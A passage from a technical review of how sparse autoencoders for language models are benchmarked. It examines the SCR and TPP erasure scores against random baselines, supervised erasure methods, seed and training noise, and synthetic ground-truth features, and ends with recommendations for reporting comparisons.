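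As with Chanin's controls, interpretability scores barely distinguish the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE from the trained one. In a single run, they scored 0.88 and 0.90. This test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so guessing would score 0.50 and the scores aren't comparable with Chanin's. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, possibly for the same reason that random directions in BERT had coherent top sentences.

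Korznikov and colleagues didn't run SCR or TPP, so their work doesn't show how partly random SAEs would do on zero-ablation. A frozen decoder would probably do badly on SCR. Among 73,728 random directions in this space, the one closest to a given concept has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it, so the SAE would have to spread gender over many latents, and zeroing 20 of them would remove little of the gender information. This is worth testing, because if a frozen decoder scored well on SCR, the drop in Chanin's shuffled SAE would be much less reassuring.

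The team recommends training all three baselines whenever someone proposes a new SAE design. Each takes about 12 hours to train on a high-end graphics card, whereas shuffling a decoder requires no training.

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. When Karvonen and colleagues did this with Pythia-1B, TPP was higher for the random copy, but SCR was much higher for the trained model, as one would hope. The comparison is hard to interpret because probes work less well on the random copy. On the sparse-probing tasks, a probe on the full activation reached 84% on the random copy and 94% on the trained model.

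### Erasing with labels and no dictionary

Someone with gender labels can erase gender without an SAE. The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation for men from the average for women and removes the component along the resulting direction from every activation. This makes the two averages equal. LEACE also makes them equal, with the smallest possible edit. A third option removes the direction that a trained gender probe uses.

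The two-number example shows how these compare with an SAE. It now needs all four groups in equal numbers. Latent A contributes (2, 0) for women and latent B contributes (3, 4) for nurses:

| Edit | Female nurse | Male nurse | Female professor | Male professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4) | (3, 4) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Zero latent A | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Difference in means | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
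| LEACE | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Remove probe direction | (3.72, 4.96) | (3, 4) | (0.72, 0.96) | (0, 0) |

The first three edits make men and women in each profession identical. Difference in means also removes part of what identifies nurses, so the distance between the professions shrinks from 5 to 4. LEACE and zeroing latent A both keep it at 5.

The last edit removes the direction of a probe with weights (1, −0.75), which classifies gender perfectly before the edit. Afterwards, this probe can no longer detect gender, but another probe can still partly predict it. If x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers, a new probe that computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ gives 6.2, 5, 1.2 and 0, and a cut-off at 5.6 classifies three of the four groups correctly. INLP would remove the new probe's direction too, which in this example would delete everything that distinguishes nurses from professors.

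LEACE and the SAE give nearly the same result here. They differ only by a shift of (1, 0), because zeroing changes the average activation and LEACE doesn't. If the tester set latent A to its average value of 1 instead of zero, the results would be identical. In practice, the shift can leave a probe's cut-off badly placed, as probably happened to the SHIFT classifier on Gemma-2-2B.

The supervised methods lose their advantage when the labels are confounded. On the biased set, which has only female nurses and male professors, the difference in means is (5, 4). Removing that direction makes the two groups identical and deletes profession along with gender, and LEACE does the same. A person reading feature cards could still zero latent A and keep latent B. SHIFT is meant for this situation, but SCR doesn't reproduce it, because the tester already has the labels and balanced data needed to train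 a gender probe and could give the same data to LEACE.

This dictionary was perfect by design, and real dictionaries do worse. The closest to a direct comparison on a language model comes from RAVEL, where Karvonen and colleagues scored 0.87 with trained directions, compared with about 0.70 for the Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's table.

Related tasks have given similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on probing under difficult conditions. According to Chanin's summary, SAE probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression when data were scarce, when labels were noisy and when the test data differed from the training data. He cites a similar result from Google DeepMind on a safety-related probing task.

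SAEs did worse than prompting and difference in means on AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025. That result is disputed. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web page, mentions a response whose title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Detection and steering also test something different from erasure. A probe can do well by finding any usable trace of a concept, and steering can work by outweighing what remains of it. The detection and steering results therefore make it more likely that supervised methods also erase better, but they don't show it.

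SAEs do better against other unsupervised methods of decomposing activations. In the SHIFT experiment, ablating neurons worked much less well than ablating latents, and Fereidouni and colleagues found that partially suppressing latents was almost always more selective than partially suppressing neurons. Karvonen and colleagues also compared SAEs with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variation as possible. PCA reconstructs activations perfectly, but nearly all its components are active on every token. SAE latents were much more interpretable than PCA components or neurons, and their lead over PCA in sparse probing grew as the number of latents rose from one to five.

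The choice of baseline matters for sparse probing too. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.65 from the activation's own entries, and every SAE they trained did significantly better. But the frozen encoder reached 0.638 with one latent, and the frozen decoder 0.692. Part of an SAE's lead over raw entries may therefore come from having tens of thousands of latents to choose from, rather than from having learned good ones.

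### Erasing well and measuring an SAE

The evidence suggests that SAEs are not the best way to erase a concept when clean labels are available, although none of these studies compared SAEs with LEACE or difference in means on SCR or TPP. Whether erasure can identify a good SAE is a separate question. Karvonen and colleagues never claimed that SAEs were the best erasure method. They acknowledge in the SAEBench paper that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, and they kept those tasks to cover more aspects of SAE quality.

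Their position is reasonable, because the test could still distinguish good SAEs from bad ones even if LEACE outperformed every SAE.

An SAE that erased gender as well as LEACE would be a useful tool, but this wouldn't show that SCR ranks SAEs correctly. Passing the shuffled-decoder control doesn't show it either, because that control separates a working dictionary from a ruined one, while researchers usually want to compare two working dictionaries whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

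Supervised erasure would still be useful in the benchmark as a check that the task is possible. If an SAE fails to erase a concept but LEACE succeeds on the same activations, the concept was linearly readable and removable, so the failure comes from the SAE or the choice of latents. If LEACE also fails, we can infer little about the SAE from its low score. RAVEL comes closest to having a scale of reference scores, with about 0.29 for a scrambled dictionary, 0.50 for no edit, 0.70 for a good public SAE and 0.87 for trained directions.

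SCR has no equivalent upper reference. Its scale tops out at the oracle's accuracy, but even perfect erasure might fall well short of that if the biased probe keeps its old weights. SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B matched the oracle's accuracy only after retraining. Applying LEACE without retraining the probe would show how much of the gap any erasure of the cue can close, and therefore whether an SCR score of 0.208 is a fifth of what is achievable or most of it.

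## Ranking sparse autoencoders and checking the benchmark itself

Researchers use SCR and TPP mainly to compare SAEs. They change an SAE's design, retrain it and check whether the score improves. This works only if a better score means a better SAE.

### The rankings in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Each design came in three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. All the SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain the results.

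On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka design scored best on SCR, TPP, RAVEL, sparse probing and feature absorption at an L0 between 40 and 200. It led by about 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. But it reconstructed activations worse than TopK and BatchTopK, and below an L0 of 100 it ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction. The original ReLU design came last on reconstruction, SCR and TPP.

Above an L0 of 200, the Matryoshka design was often no better than the others, and on Pythia-160M it had no advantage on SCR. SCR depends on how a model represents professions and demographics, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents them too weakly. That may be right, but the two models differ in many other ways.

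Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing designs at several L0s from 20 to 200, which guards against a design winning only because of noise or a favourable L0. They consider an L0 of 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise between the scores.

### Why wider dictionaries score lower

SCR got worse for most designs as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but it generally improved for the Matryoshka design. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, SCR also got worse as the dictionary grew.

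Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting makes erasure less effective with larger SAEs. An SAE with more latents may replace a general latent for female pronouns with several narrower ones, such as one for "she" at the start of a sentence and another for "her" before a noun. Zeroing 20 latents would then remove less of the concept. Training encourages a Matryoshka SAE to keep the general latent, because small portions of its dictionary have to reconstruct the activation by themselves.

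A simpler explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents from 5 to 500 and reject this explanation because designs without nesting still did worse at the larger width. But each test used the same number of latents at both widths, so the share was still four times smaller in the larger dictionary. And the ReLU design, which has no nesting, improved with width in that comparison.

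Chanin published scores for two Gemma Scope SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, which allow a comparison at equal shares. These are averages over five runs:

| Latents zeroed | SCR with 16,000 latents | SCR with 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

At N = 20, the smaller dictionary scores much higher than the larger one. But zeroing 20 latents in the larger dictionary removes the same share of its latents as zeroing 5 in the smaller one, and at that share the larger dictionary scores higher, 0.263 to 0.215. So for this pair, the number of latents zeroed explains much of the gap. It may not explain all of it, since the smaller dictionary reaches 0.410 at its best N and the larger one only 0.364. The two SAEs may also differ in L0.

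Training could contribute too. Karvonen and colleagues gave every width the same amount of data, and they note that larger dictionaries may need more.

### The same SAE, scored five times

In his audit of May 2026, Chanin first measured how much the scores change when the SAE stays the same. SAEBench aims for reproducible scores, and a fixed random seed helps with that. But repeating a run with the same seed can't show how much the result depends on the seed. Chanin ran each evaluation with five different seeds on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents:

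| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
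| Sparse probing, larger set of tasks, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The last column applies when each of two SAEs has been scored once. If a single score has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation s√2. With s known exactly, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 1.96 × s√2, or 2.77s, only 5% of the time. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, he replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

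smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

For SCR at N = 10, the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.008 = 0.031. If one SAE scores 0.174 and another scores 0.195, the difference is 0.021, so a single run of each can't show which is better. For TPP at N = 10, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself, so even an SAE that scored zero wouldn't be reliably worse than this one.

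Averaging several runs helps. With S runs of each SAE, the formula becomes

smallest reliable difference = t × s√(2/S)

where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. It is 2.78 for three runs and 2.31 for five, so the multipliers are about 2.3 and 1.5. Chanin prints 1.6 and 1.0, which are lower than his own formula gives. The 1.6 is what one gets by using 1.96 in place of t. For SCR at N = 10, the correct thresholds are about 0.018 for three runs and 0.012 for five. A difference of 0.021 between two averages of three runs would therefore just count as reliable.

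These thresholds are only a guide for other SAEs. At N = 500, for example, the standard deviation of SCR was 0.060 for an SAE on GPT-2 small, nearly three times the value in the table. The formula also assumes that the runs for the two SAEs are independent. If a researcher uses the same seeds for both, a seed that produces an unusual probe may raise or lower both scores. Taking the difference seed by seed would cancel some of that noise, so a smaller difference could be reliable.

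Noise of this size can't explain the Matryoshka lead, because a 30% lead over an SAE that scores about 0.26 on SCR is about 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.031.

### Training the same design again

Scoring one SAE repeatedly doesn't show how much the result depends on the training run. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, which differed only in how many nested portions each training step used. He trained each variant three times on 300 million tokens, scored the SAEs at regular checkpoints and divided the variation in each score into three parts:

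| Score | Between variants | Between training runs | Between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, N = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| SCR, N = 20 | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| TPP, N = 10 | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| TPP, N = 20 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Sparse probing, larger set of tasks, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |

The 15% for SCR at N = 20 is less than chance alone would produce. Each variant's average comes from three training runs, so even if the variants were equally good, their averages would vary by about a third as much as the individual runs, which here would be 68% / 3, or about 23%. These data therefore give no sign that SCR can be used to tell the variants apart. For sparse probing on the larger set of tasks, the observed figure is 27%, while chance would produce only about 3%.

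For SCR and TPP at N = 10, each of the three sets of training runs had a different best variant. Chanin doesn't treat this as separate evidence, because three random picks from four variants would all differ 38% of the time. But it shows that a researcher who trains each variant once and reports the winner could get a different winner by repeating the training.

SCR distinguishes SAEs better when they are very different. Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with either 50 or 100 active latents. The spread in SCR between these four was 3.5 to 3.9 times the noise between checkpoints for N up to 20, but only about 1.5 times for N of 50 or more. The ratio was also low for TPP at N = 10, between 1.1 and 1.6, while for reconstruction error it reached 14.2. Each SAE was trained only once, so these ratios leave out variation between training runs, which was the largest source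 of variation in SCR among the Matryoshka variants.

The benchmark's scores also agreed with one another more when the SAEs differed more. The average rank correlation between informative scores was 0.44 across the four very different SAEs and 0.08 across the four Matryoshka variants. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the SAEs in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

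### Scores that fall as training continues

A useful score should generally improve as an SAE trains. To test this, Chanin trained the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them throughout. The table gives the average change in TPP per billion tokens, leaving out the first 100 million:

| SAE | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
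| BatchTopK, 50 active | +0.039 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.046 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, 100 active | +0.016 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.056 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, 50 active | +0.037 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.028 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, 100 active | +0.019 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.029 | −0.046 |

TPP rises for all four SAEs at N = 10, but both TPP and SCR fall for all four at N = 50 and above. At N = 10, SCR also falls for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The faster decline amounts to a loss of about 0.09 over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens, three times the smallest reliable difference between single runs. Meanwhile, reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretability and the main RAVEL score all improve.

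The declines at N = 500 show only that an SAE can score lower after 1.5 billion tokens than after 100 million. Chanin says they imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but his analysis doesn't support that, because it excludes the untrained SAEs and the early part of training.

A falling score could even indicate improvement. If training concentrates each profession in fewer latents, ablating ten may be enough to disable the intended probe, and ablating the next 40 will mostly damage the other probes. TPP would then rise at N = 10 and fall at N = 50, as it does here. The decline would be harmless, but TPP at N = 50 would be penalising concentration, which it is supposed to reward.

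The drop in SCR is harder to explain this way, since it occurs even at N = 2 for the BatchTopK SAEs. Longer training may make these SAEs worse at isolating concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less feature absorption than SAEs trained on 500 million. If absorption increased during Chanin's training runs, a lower SCR could be correct. We can't tell from the training curves without a measure of the SAEs' true quality.

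### Building activations from known features

True quality is measurable on artificial activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe a way to generate them from 16,384 known features, each with a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. One activation takes four steps:

1. **Choose which features fire.** The generator draws a random number for each feature, with slight correlations between features. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold that depends on how common the feature is. The most common features fire on 40% of activations and the rarest on 0.05%.
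2. **Apply the hierarchy.** About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature can fire only if its parent fires, as "dog" implies "animal". If several children of the same parent fire, the generator keeps one at random.
3. **Choose how strongly they fire.** Typical strengths average between 4 and 5. A child also fires more strongly when its parent does.
4. **Add up the directions.** With cᵢ as the strength of feature i, dᵢ as its direction and b as a constant vector, the activation is x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b.

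On average, 34 features are active at once. The SAE trains on x without access to the directions. It has 4,096 latents, about a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real SAEs also have fewer latents than a language model has features.

Two measures compare the trained SAE with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that the directions match as closely as possible overall, then averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. The F1 score matches each latent to a feature and measures whether the latent fires when, and only when, that feature does. A perfect SAE scores 1 on both.

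Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that, on artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores but reconstructed activations poorly. This supports the SAEBench ranking without relying on SCR or TPP. However, the artificial data contain hierarchies, which the Matryoshka design exists to handle, so the result is not fully independent support for the design on real models. When feature strengths varied much more, the original L1-penalised design had the best MCC instead.

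The largest mismatch between reconstruction and quality came from matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed activations best but had poor MCC and F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed activations better, but their latents matched the true features less well. The SAEs were apparently using accidental overlaps between feature directions.

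### SCR and TPP against the truth

Chanin used this generator to test the scores themselves. He trained 35 SAEs, five designs at each of seven L0 values between 15 and 45, and built artificial versions of the SCR and TPP tasks. For SCR, the intended label might be whether feature 317 is active, and the misleading cue might be whether feature 1,422 is active. He trained the biased probe only on activations with both features or neither. For TPP, four child features of the same parent stand in for professions.

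The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC. In the last row, the classes depend on features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, so a good score should show no correlation there:

| Score | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP on features too rare to learn | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

At N = 10, SCR ranks the SAEs fairly well, but at N = 500 it tends to rank them backwards. One reason may be that 500 latents are 12% of these small dictionaries. With a perfect dictionary, the tester only has to zero one latent for a single-feature cue and at most three more for the cue's ancestors in its tree. The rest of the 500 are irrelevant to the cue, and some may carry the intended label. A worse dictionary spreads the cue over many latents, so more of the 500 ablations are useful.

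Chanin included a perfect dictionary, which has the true directions and fires exactly when it should. At N = 10, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The explanation may be similar, as ten ablations may already be too many for it. Whatever the cause, a researcher who keeps raising an SAE's SCR score may move it away from the true features.

TPP fails differently. At N = 10, it is unrelated to MCC and its correlation with F1 is −0.69, so SAEs whose latents fire at the wrong times tend to score higher. This is probably because TPP again favors a high L0, since in most of the designs F1 fell as L0 rose, while MCC stayed level or rose slightly. TPP tracks MCC better at N = 100 and N = 500, but at those settings it falls during training on Gemma-2-2B. It also tracks MCC at least as well on features the SAEs couldn't learn, so it must partly reflect something other than how well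 they represent the classes. No value of N tested gives TPP a clean result on both the training and ground-truth tests.

### How far the verdict reaches

There is a strong case for Chanin's advice to avoid SCR and TPP when N is large, because both scores then fail in more than one way, and when the SAEs being compared differ only slightly, whatever the value of N. The case against SCR is weaker at small N, where the score could separate very different SAEs and ranked the 35 artificial ones fairly well.

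The reversal at N = 500 in a small artificial dictionary doesn't prove that SCR ranks large real SAEs backwards at the same N, because zeroing 500 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. For example, zeroing 10 of 4,096 latents removes about the same share as zeroing 160 of 65,000. Even equal shares aren't necessarily equivalent tests, because the number of latents that a concept needs also matters.

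The results also vary with the artificial data. Chanin repeated the tests on three modified versions, each with five newly trained SAEs. The first column of results below covers trained SAEs only. The other two add three broken dictionaries and a perfect one. All are rank correlations with MCC at N = 10:

| Artificial data | SCR, trained SAEs | SCR, all dictionaries | TPP, all dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
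| Standard version | +0.65 | +0.64 | +0.18 |
| More variable strengths | +0.90 | +0.64 | +0.75 |
| Features fire half as often | +0.30 | +0.55 | +0.65 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.77 |

Chanin treats the swing from +0.90 to −0.10 as a serious failure of SCR, but five SAEs are too few to support that on their own. They can be ranked in 120 ways, five of which give a correlation of at least +0.90, so a meaningless score would do that well about 4% of the time. With only five SAEs, a correlation of −0.10 is compatible with a moderately good score or a useless one. Chanin also used only one random draw of tasks for each modified version.

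TPP does better than his summary suggests, correlating well with quality on all three modified versions. Part of this must come from including broken dictionaries, which are easy to rank last, but the standard version also included them and gave a correlation of only +0.18. TPP may therefore be better than its result on the standard version implies, though nobody knows which version is closest to a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they could not set the number of features, the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy from real data, and that real models may contain phenomena they didn't think to include.

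The training tests use just one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and each of the four long runs has a single training seed. Only the noise measurements cover several language models, and their pattern was similar across Gemma, GPT-2 small and a Llama model.

Chanin found sparse probing on the larger set of tasks to be the most reliable score. It uses 113 datasets, compared with two each for SCR and TPP, and chooses the strength of the probe's penalty by cross-validation. He suggests the other scores could improve in the same ways. But sparse probing ignores the decoder, so it can't replace an erasure test. RAVEL uses the decoder, and its scores had little noise and improved during training. But Chanin couldn't check it against known features because it requires a real language model.

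### SCR and TPP in later studies

The audit is a reason to reread studies that rely on these scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on between 5 and 500 million tokens. More data sometimes raised SCR and sometimes lowered it, and TPP hardly changed. The paper suggests that separating classes takes relatively little data. But the dictionaries changed a great deal. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, closely matched those of the SAE trained on 500 million. Different dictionaries can separate classes equally well, but a score that detects differences poorly would give the same result.

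Chanin's results also bear on the study of self-trained language models by Gupte and colleagues. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference in TPP changed sign between generations and between layers, as noise would. The difference in SCR was more consistent, appearing in later generations and generally growing with depth. Gupte and colleagues trained each series of language models only once, so their error bars include variation from adapting the SAE but not from training the models. Their main conclusions don't depend on either score.

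### How to report a comparison

Someone who still wants to compare two designs by erasure can avoid most of these problems with more runs and fuller reporting:

1. Train both designs on the same data, at the same width and at several L0s between 20 and 200. Show the score at each L0.
2. Train each design at least three times with different seeds. For a claim about a design, the number of training runs matters more than the number of times each SAE is scored.
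3. Score every SAE with the same set of evaluation seeds, ideally five, and average the results for each SAE.
4. Choose the main value of N before looking at the scores, but report the others too. If the dictionaries differ in width, also compare them at equal shares of latents zeroed.
5. Report what the score consists of: the intended and unintended drops for TPP, and the accuracy on both labels for SCR.
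6. Score a copy with a shuffled decoder and several earlier checkpoints. If the score falls while other measures improve, find out why before using it to rank designs.
7. Report RAVEL and the larger set of sparse-probing tasks alongside the erasure scores, and say so if they disagree.
8. Compare the difference between the designs with the variation between training runs.

The last step can change a conclusion. Suppose three training runs of design A have average SCR scores of 0.31, 0.27 and 0.33, and three runs of design B have 0.26, 0.29 and 0.25. The averages are 0.303 and 0.267, a difference of about 0.037. That difference would easily exceed the 0.012 threshold for evaluation noise if the researcher had trained each design once and scored each SAE five times. But the standard deviation between training runs is about 0.026, so with three runs of each design the smallest reliable difference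 is 2.27 × 0.026, or about 0.059. The researcher can report that A scored higher in this experiment, but not that A is the better design.
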